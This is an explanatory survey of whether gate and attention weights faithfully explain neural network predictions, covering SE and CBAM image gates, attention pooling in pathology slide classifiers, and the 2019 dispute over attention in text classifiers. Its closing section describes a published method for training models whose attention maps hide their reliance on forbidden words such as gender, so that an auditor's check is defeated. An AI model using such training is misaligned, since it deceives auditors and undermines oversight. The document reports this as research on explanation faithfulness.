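The plots show that the gate values in deeper layers contain information about the class, but not that later layers use it. Deep channels tend to respond differently to goldfish and planes even without gates, and an SE gate computes its values from the averages of those channels. Even a gate with random weights would therefore usually give the two classes different values.

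### Removing channels in order of gate value

*Gather-Excite* includes a more direct test. For each test image, Hu and colleagues ranked the channels of one block by gate value and set a growing share of the gate values to zero, starting with the lowest in one version of the test and the highest in the other. They ran both versions in three blocks of a network whose gates use a learned weighted sum instead of the plain average, and repeated them on an SE network.

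When the lowest-ranked channels were removed first, the network kept much of its accuracy at the beginning and lost it faster later. Removing the highest-ranked channels first caused most of the loss early. The SE network showed broadly the same pattern. This is evidence that gate values track which channels the network uses, and the medical studies of spatial gates provide no comparable evidence.

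Part of the result follows from arithmetic, however. A gate value of 0.05 already removes 95% of a channel's contribution to the block, so setting it to zero usually changes little. Hu and colleagues compared only the two opposite orders. Finding out how much information the ranking adds would require comparing it with a random order and with an order based on the size of each channel after gating. They also measured accuracy over the whole ImageNet validation set, so a ranking could do well on average and still be wrong for many individual images. Finally, zeroing many channels at once gives the next layer inputs unlike those it was trained on, as blanking out pixels does.

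Gate values are also used for pruning, which permanently deletes channels to make a network smaller. *UCP* uses SE gate values to choose which channels to delete, but Yamamoto and Maeno (2018), in *PCAS*, found these values a poor basis for that choice. They attached gates to a frozen network, trained only the gates, and averaged each channel's gate value over the training images. They then deleted the channels with the lowest averages and retrained the rest of the network.

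With sigmoid gates, the averages were nearly the same for every channel. Yamamoto and Maeno explain that a fully trained network already works best as it is, so gate values near 1 give the best accuracy. They got better results with a softmax, where raising one channel's value lowers the others. They used the softmax gates to choose which channels to delete from a ResNet-50, and removing half of them lowered accuracy by only 0.04 points after retraining.

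As with ROAR, this result describes the retrained network, not the original one. Yamamoto and Maeno also found channels whose gate values were low only for particular classes. A channel's average gate value over all images hides this, so it is a poor guide to the channel's role in any one prediction.

### CBAM: a channel gate followed by a spatial gate

Woo, Park and colleagues (2018), in *CBAM*, extended the SE gate and added a spatial gate after it. The name stands for Convolutional Block Attention Module. For a feature map F, the module computes

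M_c = sigmoid(MLP(average of F over locations) + MLP(maximum of F over locations))

F′ = M_c · F

M_s = sigmoid(conv(average of F′ over channels, maximum of F′ over channels))

F″ = M_s · F′

MLP is a two-layer bottleneck like the one in SE, with the same weights used for both inputs, and conv is a single 7 × 7 filter. The maximum adds information that the average loses. Suppose one channel has a 9 in one cell and 0 in eight others, while another has a 1 in all nine cells. Both average 1, so SE receives the same input from each, but their maxima are 9 and 1.

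The spatial gate takes no context from a deeper layer, unlike the additive gate in Attention U-Net. It reduces all the channels at a location to their average and maximum, so it receives no information about which channels are active. If a fur channel has the value 4 at one location, a wheel channel has the value 4 at another, and all other channels are zero, both locations have the same average and maximum. A bright spot on the gate's map therefore reflects how strong the features are in that area, whatever they represent.

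Like SE, CBAM acts on F(x) before the addition. It lowered ResNet-50's error from 24.56% to 22.66%, while SE lowered it to 23.14%. ResNeXt-50, a related network, had nearly the same error with either module.

### Grad-CAM pictures and human raters

Woo and colleagues argue that CBAM helps a network focus on the target object. They made Grad-CAM heatmaps for ResNet-50 with no gates, with SE, and with CBAM, and found that the CBAM network's heatmaps covered the object best. In the conference version of the paper, *Convolutional Block Attention Module* (2018), they also asked people to judge the heatmaps.

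Woo and colleagues randomly selected 50 images that both the plain network and the CBAM network had classified correctly. For each image, 25 people saw the correct label and the regions where each network's Grad-CAM value was at least 0.6, then answered the question, "Given class label, which region seems more class-discriminative?" Of the 1,250 votes, 667 (53%) were for CBAM, 288 (23%) were for the plain network and 295 (24%) were ties. Woo and colleagues describe this result as improved interpretability.

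The raters judged Grad-CAM maps and never saw the gate values. Grad-CAM works on networks with or without gates, so the votes show at most that adding CBAM changed the network in a way that made its Grad-CAM maps more convincing. The study provides no evidence on whether CBAM's channel weights or spatial maps explain the network's predictions.

The votes also do not show that the CBAM network's heatmaps are more faithful. Raters judged which region *seems* to distinguish the class, so their answers measure plausibility. A faithful heatmap may include background that raters would prefer to exclude, as when a network recognizes a car by the road. The two networks' maps could be equally faithful. Because the sample excluded errors, the study also cannot show whether either kind of map would help someone understand a mistake.

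Woo and colleagues conjecture that the gain in accuracy comes from accurate attention and from suppressing irrelevant clutter. Swapping gate values between images, which the medical studies did not do, would help to test this.

### Why channel gates are hard to read

An SE-ResNet-50 has 16 gated blocks and produces 15,104 gate values for every image. Each value belongs to a channel identified only by a number. To interpret a value of 0.9 for channel 311, someone first has to work out what that channel responds to, usually by looking at many images that activate it.

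Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, cite research showing that channels often respond to several unrelated concepts. If a channel responds to both dogs' faces and the fronts of cars, a high gate value for a photograph of a dog in a car doesn't show whether the dog or the car mattered. Ordinary convolutions also mix the channels afresh at each layer, so findings about channel 311 in one layer generally don't apply to channel 311 in the next. To address this, Farvardin and Chapman designed a network that assigns each channel of the last layer to one class.

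Gates may make it harder to say what each channel represents. In *Gather-Excite*, Hu and colleagues measured how strongly each channel favours a single class over the others. Deep in the network, channels were less selective with gates than without them, though the effect was weaker for SE than for the gate with the learned sum. They hypothesise that a network without access to wider context needs more specialised channels to resolve ambiguous patterns.

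A channel gate value also contains no information about location, because the gate multiplies the channel's whole grid by one number. *Region Aware Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks for Image Segmentation* (2026) gives the formula. If a channel responds to orange surfaces, the gate scales its response to a goldfish and to an orange curtain behind it by the same factor. Sun and colleagues therefore used only the spatial gate to interpret their heart-scan network and kept the SE gate for performance. They write that SE modules "do not offer an obvious method of interpretability".

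*Interpretation of Feature Space using Multi-Channel Attentional Sub-Networks* (Kimura and Tanaka, 2019) addressed the lack of location by giving each channel its own spatial map. The network recognizes 40 attributes in photographs of faces, such as smiling or black hair, and computes a separate set of 128 maps for each attribute. The maps show that the network focuses on the mouth for "mouth slightly open" and on a wider region including the eyes for "smiling". But the channels are still identified only by number, and many are nearly duplicates. Channel 64, for example, has a correlation of 0.97 with at least five others. Because of this redundancy, a low gate value for one channel does not mean that its information is unimportant.

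Even if we knew what a channel detects and where, its SE gate value would not show which class the channel supports. Unlike Grad-CAM, an SE gate uses one set of positive channel weights for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the values are the same whether we want to explain why the network chose "goldfish" or why it rejected "plane".

### Little change in where inference happens

If gates changed how a network reaches its predictions, they might also change which layers contribute most to them. SE gives early layers a summary of the whole image, which they would otherwise lack. *Should You Go Deeper?* (Richter, Schöning and colleagues, 2021) tested this by adding SE, a spatial gate or CBAM to ResNet18, an 18-layer network, and training it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

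At each layer, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from that layer's output. If a probe does better than the previous layer's probe, the layer has brought the network closer to a solution. They also measured each layer's saturation, the percentage of independent directions in its output needed to account for 99% of the output's variation. Low saturation over several consecutive layers suggests that those layers contribute little.

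The network's final accuracy depended on the type of gate, but neither measurement changed substantially at any depth. The result was the same when Richter and colleagues removed the connections that carry x past the convolutions. They conclude that gates mainly affect how a layer extracts features and do not change how work is divided between layers.

In ResNet18, probe accuracy stopped improving before the last layers, with or without gates. Gates in those layers still assign high and low values to channels for every image, which is another reason for caution about gate values. However, the experiment covers only one small network and one dataset of tiny images, and probes measure what information is available at a layer, which is not always what the network uses.

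## Gated attention pooling in digital pathology

A scanned tissue slide can measure 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, far too many for an image classifier to process at once. Software therefore cuts the slide into small patches, and a pretrained network called an encoder turns each patch into a vector of features. The slides in *A deep learning framework for efficient pathology image analysis* (Neidlinger, Lenz and colleagues, 2025) averaged about 18,000 patches.

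Pathologists usually record one diagnosis for the whole slide without marking the patches that show it. Learning from such labels is called multiple instance learning (MIL). In the simplest version, a slide is positive if at least one patch contains tumour.

Gated attention pooling gives each patch of a slide a weight and passes the weighted sum of the patch vectors to a classifier. In the basic form, the classifier receives nothing else, so no patch can bypass the gate. The encoder also processes each patch separately, so a patch's vector contains no information from the rest of the slide. This design avoids two problems that affect gates in U-Nets and ResNets, so gate values should be most likely to explain predictions in this setting.

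### Pooling with two branches

The pooling step must combine any number of patch vectors, in any order, into one vector. Averaging them does this, but the normal patches can hide the signal from a small tumour. In *DTFD-MIL*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2022) compared pooling methods on CAMELYON-16, a set of lymph node slides in which most tumours are small. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive slide above a random negative one. Averaging the tumour probabilities predicted for each patch gave an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing, while taking the highest probability gave 0.85.

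Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, replaced these fixed rules with a learned weighted average. For a patch *k* with vector hₖ, the gated version computes

sₖ = w · (tanh(Vhₖ) ⊙ sigmoid(Uhₖ))

aₖ = e^(sₖ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

z = Σₖ aₖhₖ

V and U are learned matrices, w is a learned vector, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The classifier receives z. Because the weights aₖ add up to one, z does not grow with the number of patches.

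The simpler version has only the tanh branch. Between −1 and 1, tanh(x) is close to x, so the score is nearly a weighted sum, in which each feature has the same effect whatever the others are. Multiplying by a sigmoid lets one feature switch off the effect of another. This sigmoid gates the hidden units of the scoring function, whereas the softmax weight aₖ gates the patch itself. The heatmaps display aₖ.

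Take three patches with two features each. The first feature is high where cell nuclei look abnormal and the second is high where the image is blurred. Let the scoring function have a single hidden unit, with V = (1, 0), U = (1, −2) and w = 4:

| Step | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | (2, 0) | (2, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Tanh branch | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Sigmoid branch | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
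| Score (product × 4) | 3.40 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Softmax weight | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Weighted features | (1.84, 0) | (0.10, 0.10) | (0, 0.03) |

The slide vector is the sum of the last row, (1.94, 0.13). A and B look equally abnormal, but the sigmoid branch lowers B's weight because B is blurred. With the tanh branch alone, A and B would each receive about half of the weight.

Suppose the classifier's score for tumour is twice the first entry of the slide vector minus three times the second. A adds 0.92 × 4 = 3.68 to this score, B adds 0.05 × (4 − 6) = −0.10, and C adds 0.03 × (−3) = −0.09. B and C therefore slightly lower the tumour score, but a heatmap of the weights cannot show this.

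### How the heatmaps became standard evidence

Doctors want to see the regions behind a diagnosis, but marking those regions by hand for training is slow and expensive. Attention pooling can produce a heatmap after training on slide labels alone. Earlier MIL methods that classified each patch separately could also highlight patches, but Ilse and colleagues noted that these methods had low accuracy on individual patches. They presented attention weights as a way to find the patches that trigger the slide's label, and cited European data protection law as giving people a right to an explanation.

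Their claim was more careful than much later practice. They wrote that, in a positive slide, high weights should *ideally* go to patches that are likely to be positive, and they called the weights a proxy for patch scores. As with other gates, training does not enforce this.

Pathologists and regulators still disagree about how much explanations matter. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) describe a panel of 37 experts who rated accuracy and performance on new data as essential for AI tests of tumour markers, but explainability only as recommended. Innani and colleagues take a middle position, and they also distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones, though they use different terms.

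### Bright spots on tumour-free slides

Zhang and colleagues trained a standard gated model on CAMELYON-16 and drew heatmaps for parts of five slides. On the tumour-free slides, the attention maps always contained strong false positives. The researchers judged this by eye and did not report a rate.

Attention heatmaps can show bright patches on slides without tumour, largely because of how the maps are made. Softmax weights add up to one even when a slide contains no tumour. The usual display then rescales the weights on each slide so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Unless all the weights are equal, at least one patch appears at full brightness on every slide. That patch may be a clear example of normal tissue, and the model may have classified the slide correctly because of it, in which case the mistake is to read brightness as tumour.

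The rescaling can also make nearly equal weights look very different. If a slide has 10,000 patches with weights between 0.00009 and 0.00011, the map still runs from black to full brightness, although the pooled vector hardly differs from a plain average.

Neidlinger and colleagues trained gated models on 31 tasks, such as predicting gene mutations from tissue, and found that the attention weights were often nearly even. A median of 42% of patches held half of the total weight, compared with 50% under equal weights. The average AUC was 0.723, almost the same as the 0.720 from plain averaging. The weights were concentrated on fewer patches in tasks with obvious visual differences, such as telling two types of lung cancer apart. A heatmap for a subtle task therefore needs a scale showing the actual weights.

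### Synthetic sets with known key items

On real slides it is hard to know which patches should matter. Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, built sets of 250 items in which they knew which items mattered. The items were random vectors, handwritten digits or protein measurements from single cells. In the simplest task, a set was positive if it contained any item of one key type. The other two tasks had two key types, and a positive set had to contain both (AND) or exactly one (XOR).

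For each of the nine combinations, they picked the five model configurations with the highest validation accuracy and trained each 100 times with different random seeds. They used the tanh branch without the sigmoid. They then measured how often a key item in a positive set had a higher weight than an unimportant one, where 0.5 is chance.

The averages ranged from 0.59 to 0.84, so the weights usually carried some information about the key items. But in 22 of the 45 configurations, at least a tenth of the runs scored below 0.65. Accuracy was a poor predictor of these scores. On the simplest task with random vectors, every run reached 100% validation accuracy, yet in one configuration the scores for the attention weights differed by as much as 0.74 between runs.

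In the simplest task, about half of the items in a positive set were key items. A plain average is then enough to tell positive sets from negative ones, so a model can do well without a selective gate. Haab and colleagues found that the models with low scores gave most items nearly equal weights. A low score therefore does not show that the weights misrepresent the model, which may have used all the items. Results differed for sets with very few key items, which are more like slides with a small tumour.

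To fix this, they averaged the attention weights of 20 models with several configurations. This eliminated the bad maps in seven of the nine combinations, and in the worst remaining case 15% of the maps were still bad. Averaging is useful to a researcher who wants to find important cells in the data, but a hospital that uses one of the 20 models learns little from the average about that model's predictions.

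On real slides, too, a model can classify accurately while its attention map locates tumours poorly. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) used the CAMELYON-16 slides, on which experts have outlined the tumours, to measure how well attention ranks tumour patches above others. Standard attention pooling scored 93% by area under the precision-recall curve, and its AUC for classifying slides was 98.7%. TransMIL had a higher slide AUC, 99.9%, but scored only 28% on tumour patches. A likely reason is that TransMIL, a Transformer, mixes information between patches before classifying the slide.

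### Keeping and removing the top patches

Finding the tumour is still not the same as using it. Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, tested sufficiency and necessity directly, with nine MIL designs on nine datasets. They kept only the patches with the highest attention weights, or removed them, and measured the change in performance. Four datasets involved classification, which they scored by Macro-F1, the F1 score averaged equally over the classes. The other five involved survival, which they scored by the C-index, the share of patient pairs that a model ranks in the right order. The table averages the changes over all nine:

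| Patches selected by | Change when only these are kept | Change when these are removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.180 | +0.001 |
| Attention weight | −0.078 | −0.033 |
| Gradient | −0.063 | −0.042 |
| GCE-MIL's selector | +0.004 | −0.176 |

Li and Su conclude that attention fails both tests. However, keeping the patches with the highest attention avoids more than half of the loss that comes from keeping random patches, and removing them does more harm than removing random ones. The attention ranking is therefore informative about what the models use, but the highest-ranked patches do not account for all of it.

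Removing patches from a slide is a cleaner test than blanking out pixels in a photograph, because a slide with fewer patches is still a valid input. However, a set made up only of top-ranked patches may be almost entirely tumour, which is rare in training data.

### Why redundancy defeats a necessity test

Li and Su themselves explain the small loss from removing attended patches in a way that does not count against attention. They ran a standard attention model on slides from BRACS, a breast tissue dataset with seven lesion types. They called a set of patches sufficient if the model, given only that set, predicted the same class with a probability at most 0.05 lower. After finding one such set, they removed it and searched the remaining patches for another.

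With sets of eight patches, 72.67% of the slides had at least two sufficient sets with no patch in common, and about half had at least three. Random sets were almost never sufficient. Choosing patches by attention weight instead of by the search gave at least two sufficient sets on 71% of slides. The evidence on these slides is repeated in several places, and high attention weights often fall on more than one of them.

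To see what this does to a necessity test, suppose a slide has two tumour regions. Region A has 40% of the total attention weight, region B has 30%, and normal tissue has the rest. A tumour feature has the value 1 in both regions and 0 elsewhere, so its pooled value z equals the tumour's share of the weight. Let the probability of tumour be sigmoid(10z − 2):

| Patches given to the model | z | Probability of tumour |
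|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| All except A | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| All except B | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| All except A and B | 0 | 0.12 |
| Only A | 1.00 | >0.99 |

Region A provided more than half of the tumour signal in the original prediction, but removing it lowers the probability by only 0.04. The drop is small because the softmax redistributes A's weight among the remaining patches, raising B's share from 30% to 50%, and because the sigmoid is nearly flat at high probabilities. The predicted class stays the same, so Macro-F1 would not change.

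Region A fails the necessity test even though the heatmap correctly marked it as the region the model used most. A small drop after removing the highlighted patches therefore cannot show that the model ignored them. The sufficiency result is harder to dismiss, because a sufficient set of patches passes that test regardless of what other evidence is on the slide.

Redundancy also affects post-hoc methods that hide one patch at a time. When Li and Su ranked patches this way, removing the top ones lowered performance by 0.052, only slightly more than removing the patches ranked highest by attention. Removing whole groups of similar patches is a fairer test. In the example, the model's dependence on tumour becomes obvious only when both A and B are removed.

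### Signed patch scores

Additive MIL changes the order of two steps so that every patch has its own score. Afonso, Bhawsar and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning*, describe the method, which Javed and colleagues proposed. If ψ is the classifier, the two designs compute

attention MIL: slide score = ψ(Σ aₖhₖ)

Additive MIL: slide score = Σ ψ(aₖhₖ)

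In the additive version, each term is a patch's positive or negative contribution to a class, and the contributions add up exactly to the slide score. In the example with two tumour regions, both would get credit, even though removing either one changes little. A patch's contribution does not predict the exact effect of removing that patch, because the softmax would change the weights of all the others.

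However, the classifier in Additive MIL cannot combine features from different patches. Afonso and colleagues found a small drop in performance when detecting lung tumours, with an AUC of 0.96 for Additive MIL and 0.97 for attention MIL. Chraki and colleagues found slightly lower AUCs on four slide datasets and almost no difference in accuracy on a fifth. The drop was larger on a synthetic task where the label depends on pairs of items, with AUC falling from 86% to 81%.

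xMIL instead computes signed scores for a trained model without changing its design. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, a post-hoc method that starts from the class score and passes it back through the network. At each layer, the method divides the score among the inputs according to their contributions, until each patch has a share.

Another post-hoc method, from Zhang and colleagues, applies Grad-CAM to the pooling step and converts the results into a tumour probability for each patch. On tumour-free slides, their maps correctly marked most of the false positives as negative. However, the researchers left probabilities near 0.5 out of these pictures, which removed clutter from their own maps but not from the attention maps.

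These approaches agree when the classifier is linear. The slide score c · z is then a sum of patch contributions aₖ(c · hₖ). Additive MIL gives these values, and so does basic relevance propagation if it treats the attention weights as fixed. Zhang and colleagues' signal for each patch is also the same before they convert it to a probability. For such a model, multiplying each patch's attention weight by its class score turns an attention map into a signed one.

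### Training a model to depend on few patches

Li and Su add a selector to an existing MIL model and train the two together. For each patch, the selector computes a sigmoid gate value π, and a penalty keeps the average of these values near 5%. In models with attention pooling, the selector adds log π to the patch's score, which multiplies the patch's term in the softmax by π. The sigmoid becomes steeper during training, so most gate values end up close to 0 or 1.

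The selector also compares patches with eight short descriptions, such as "gland formation" and "mitotic activity". A patch that matches a description has a response r between 0 and 1, and the coverage of that description is

coverage = 1 − Π(1 − πₖrₖ)

where Π multiplies over all patches. Two fully selected patches with responses of 0.8 give a coverage of 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96, and a third adds only 0.03. The formula therefore favours patches that show something new over more copies of the same pattern. For the final selection, the method keeps patches with gate values above 0.5 and adds others until every description has a coverage of at least 0.95.

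With this selector, keeping only the chosen patches did not lower Macro-F1 on average, while removing them lowered it by 0.176. Average Macro-F1 on the full slides also rose by 0.024. The descriptions seem to matter, since replacing them with random ones reduced the drop from removal to about a quarter of its size.

The selection should be interpreted cautiously because, by the paper's formula, a patch with zero similarity to a description still has a response of 0.23, so twelve such patches are enough to "cover" a feature absent from the slide. Some reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. Li and Su give the average score from the selected patches alone as both 0.722 and 0.533.

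*ReaMIL* (Jung, Choi and Kim, 2026) uses a more direct training signal. Its selector splits each slide into a keep set and a drop set, and the model classifies both as well as the full slide. Training penalises the model if it assigns the true class too low a probability from the keep set or too high a probability from the drop set. Further penalties favour a small keep set whose parts are close together.

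On a lung cancer dataset with about 6,000 patches per slide, the model needed an average of 8.2 patches to reach 90% confidence in the true class. AUC rose from 0.969 to 0.983. Jung and colleagues did not count the patches that an ordinary model needs, arguing that it has no selector to rank them. Attention weights could have ranked them, and the BRACS results suggest that the comparison matters, because an ordinary attention model often had several sufficient sets of eight patches.

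The penalty on the drop set also changes what necessity means. If a slide has two tumour regions and the selector keeps one, training penalises the model for recognising the other. The model can reduce the penalty by selecting both regions or by learning to ignore the second. If it learns to ignore the second, the selected patches become necessary because training taught the model to disregard equivalent evidence, which a pathologist would not want.

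Both methods train a new model along with its explanation. Their selections may be faithful to that model, but they don't show which patches an existing attention model used.

### A second map for evidence against the prediction

CAR-MIL, by Chraki and colleagues, trains two sets of attention weights that share one encoder and one classifier. The first set produces the prediction. The second is trained to give less support to the true class while keeping its attention scores close to those of the first. Patches that receive more weight in the second set than in the first should therefore be evidence against the prediction.

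They tested this on sets of handwritten digits. In the pairs task, a set is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4. In the four-class task, the label depends on whether the set contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent, for finding supporting items and for the average over supporting and opposing items:

| Source of the item scores | Pairs: supporting | Pairs: both kinds | Four classes: supporting | Four classes: both kinds |
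|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 76.9 | 61.5 | 86.8 | 53.1 |
| Additive MIL's patch scores | 66.7 | 67.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Attention model, one item at a time | 78.5 | 78.5 | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| CAR-MIL's two maps | 85.7 | 84.6 | 86.8 | 89.7 |

Most of CAR-MIL's advantage over ordinary attention is in finding opposing items. The test counted ordinary attention's low weights as opposing evidence, although a low weight may just mean that an item is irrelevant. The third row is a stronger comparison. It shows the predictions of the first row's attention model when given each item alone. On the four-class task, this method came within two points of CAR-MIL without retraining.

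Chraki and colleagues removed patches from breast cancer slides in order from most to least important. CAR-MIL's confidence fell steadily, while the ordinary model's sometimes rose again. They ranked CAR-MIL's patches by the difference between its two maps, so the result supports using the maps together but does not show that the first map alone is faithful.

The second map also depends on how training measures closeness between the two sets of scores. With absolute differences, the two maps were consistently opposed on BRACS slides, with an average correlation of −0.67. With a measure based on the angle between them, the correlation averaged 0.20 but varied widely, so the second map often did not show the opposite of the first. The angle-based version was more accurate at classification on BRACS, at 43.1% against 40.8%.

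## Attention weights in text classifiers: the dispute over explanation

Many text classifiers pool words the way pathology models pool patches, and researchers display the gate values, here called attention weights, as shading over the text. A text encoder usually combines information from different words before the gate weights them, whereas a pathology encoder usually processes each patch separately. In 2019, several groups tested whether the shading explains predictions and reached conflicting conclusions.

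### A gate on top of a recurrent encoder

Most of the dispute concerned one type of model, a bidirectional LSTM encoder followed by an attention gate. The LSTM is a recurrent network that reads the text word by word, once from each end, and updates an internal memory as it goes. The vector hᵢ for word *i* joins the two memories at that word, so it can contain information from the whole text. The gate is the simpler form of attention pooling, with only the tanh branch. It gives word *i* the score sᵢ = c · tanh(Whᵢ + b), a softmax turns the scores into weights αᵢ, and the classifier receives only the weighted sum Σ αᵢhᵢ. If the task has a second text, such as a question about a passage, the score becomes sᵢ = c · tanh(W₁hᵢ + W₂q), where the vector q summarises the second text.

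Mixing can make the weights almost irrelevant. Take the review "what a waste of time" and a linear classifier. The table shows invented values for the evidence of a negative review in each word's vector, and the resulting probabilities when one word has 80% of the weight and the others have 5% each:

| | Words encoded separately | Recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|
| what | 0 | 4 |
| a | 0 | 4.5 |
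| waste | 5 | 5 |
| of | 0 | 4.5 |
| time | 1 | 4 |
| Probability of "negative", 80% on "waste" | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Probability of "negative", 80% on "a" | 0.57 | 0.99 |

With the recurrent encoder, the vector at "a" already contains the news about "waste", so moving the weight there changes almost nothing.

### Weak correlations and interchangeable weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on film reviews, news, hospital notes and several tasks that take two texts as input.

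For the comparison, they measured each word's importance by the gradient of the output with respect to that word, and by how much the output changed when they left the word out. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. A tau of 0.37 means that the two rankings agree on a little over two-thirds of all word pairs. Ranges in the table cover the different classes, and SNLI is a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither:

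| Dataset | Recurrent encoder, gradient | Recurrent encoder, leave-one-out | Words encoded separately, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

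Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than with attention on every dataset except SNLI. Noise might explain the low values, since most words in a long text hardly matter and their ranking is close to random, but it should also have lowered the correlations in the last column. Jain and Wallace concede that attention may still agree with gradients and leave-one-out scores on the few most important words.

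Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention weights would change the prediction by altering only those weights and keeping the rest of the trained network fixed. In one negative film review, the model put most of its attention on "waste". They found weights that highlighted "was" instead and gave the same output, a 0.01 probability of a positive review. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. For each text, they also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value. The difference was often close to the largest possible.

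Hospital notes that the model labelled as positive for diabetes were an exception. A few words in such notes strongly indicate diabetes, and moving attention weight away from them changed the prediction.

### Alternative weights need a model that produces them

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but not the search for alternative weights. An average IMDb review has 179 words, so for each such review the search could choose a new set of 179 weights to match a single output. No trained model had produced the resulting weights. They also argued that a second explanation for a prediction does not make the first one false.

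They therefore trained complete adversarial models. The training loss rewarded an adversary for matching the original model's outputs and for giving different attention weights. They also trained a simpler network that processes each word separately and takes its attention weights ready-made from another model. If those weights mark informative words, the simpler network should do well. The table gives F1 scores for adversaries whose weights were 83% to 93% of the maximum distance from the originals. SST is a set of single sentences from film reviews:

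| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| LSTM, adversarial weights | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Separate words, the LSTM's learned weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Separate words, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
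| Separate words, adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The second row raises a problem for both sides. With equal weights, the LSTM did nearly as well on SST as with learned weights, and on two news datasets the difference was less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news datasets because attention weights that a model does not need can hardly explain its predictions.

The adversarial models' results confirm part of the original claim. On IMDb, a trained model with almost entirely different attention weights was as accurate as the original. On the diabetes dataset, weights that different reduced F1 by 0.085, but an adversary at about 60% of the maximum distance matched the original's score. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that these results should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the one true explanation of a prediction.

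They also conclude from the last three rows that learned weights capture which words matter. This is convincing as a claim about the data, but it doesn't show which words the LSTM relied on. The network that processes words separately is a different model, and the IMDb adversary shows that an LSTM can classify well with weights that work poorly in that network. The weights may also reveal the answer, because they come from an LSTM that has processed the whole review. The LSTM could, for instance, give more weight to praise in reviews it classifies as positive and to complaints in the rest.

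### Removing word vectors until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test. They checked only whether attention weights rank the vectors entering the gate by their importance to the prediction, regardless of which words those vectors represent. For each text, they set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

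Removing the highest attention weight usually affected the prediction more than removing a randomly chosen one, but often neither had much effect. In models that pool sentences, removing either one left the decision unchanged for 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset. Part of the reason is that documents can contain redundant evidence, as slides with two tumour regions do.

Serrano and Smith then removed vectors in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. They compared the attention ranking with a random one and with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. The attention ranking often required fewer removals than the random one. But in every model with an encoder that mixes words, cases where the gradient ranking required fewer removals than attention outnumbered the opposite cases by at least 1.6 to 1.

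The results depended heavily on the encoder. In recurrent models, decisions did not change until a large share of the vectors had been removed. Decisions changed much earlier in models that mix only neighbouring words, and earlier still in models without mixing. In the models without mixing, attention ranked the vectors about as well as gradients did, or better.

The gradient order also has an advantage that has little to do with finding influential words, because it ranks vectors that support the decision first. Attention may rank opposing evidence highly, and removing that evidence only strengthens the decision. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that attention might do better if importance were defined as influence towards any class.

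Algebra can show exactly where attention weights and removal scores part ways. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) takes a mathematical approach to the same comparison. For a linear classifier, let vᵢ be the evidence in word *i*'s vector and S = Σ αᵢvᵢ the total score. Removing word *i* and rescaling the other weights lowers the score by

αᵢ(vᵢ − S) / (1 − αᵢ)

The effect depends on the weight and on how far the word's evidence is from the weighted average. In this example, S is 2:

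| Word | Weight | Evidence | Weight × evidence | Drop when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.33 |

Word A has the highest weight and contributes most to the sum, but removing it doesn't change the score because the remaining words have the same average. A recurrent encoder makes all the vᵢ similar, so nearly every removal has a small effect. The formula also shows that part of the dispute is about what importance means, since A ranks first by its contribution to the score but last by the effect of removing it.

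### Models trained to hide what they use

An auditor might check the attention weights to see whether a hiring model uses gender. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a developer could defeat this check by adding a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = −λ log(1 − total attention on the forbidden words)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 4.6λ when the forbidden words receive 99% of the attention and 0.01λ when they receive 1%. It does not discourage the model from using those words in its predictions.

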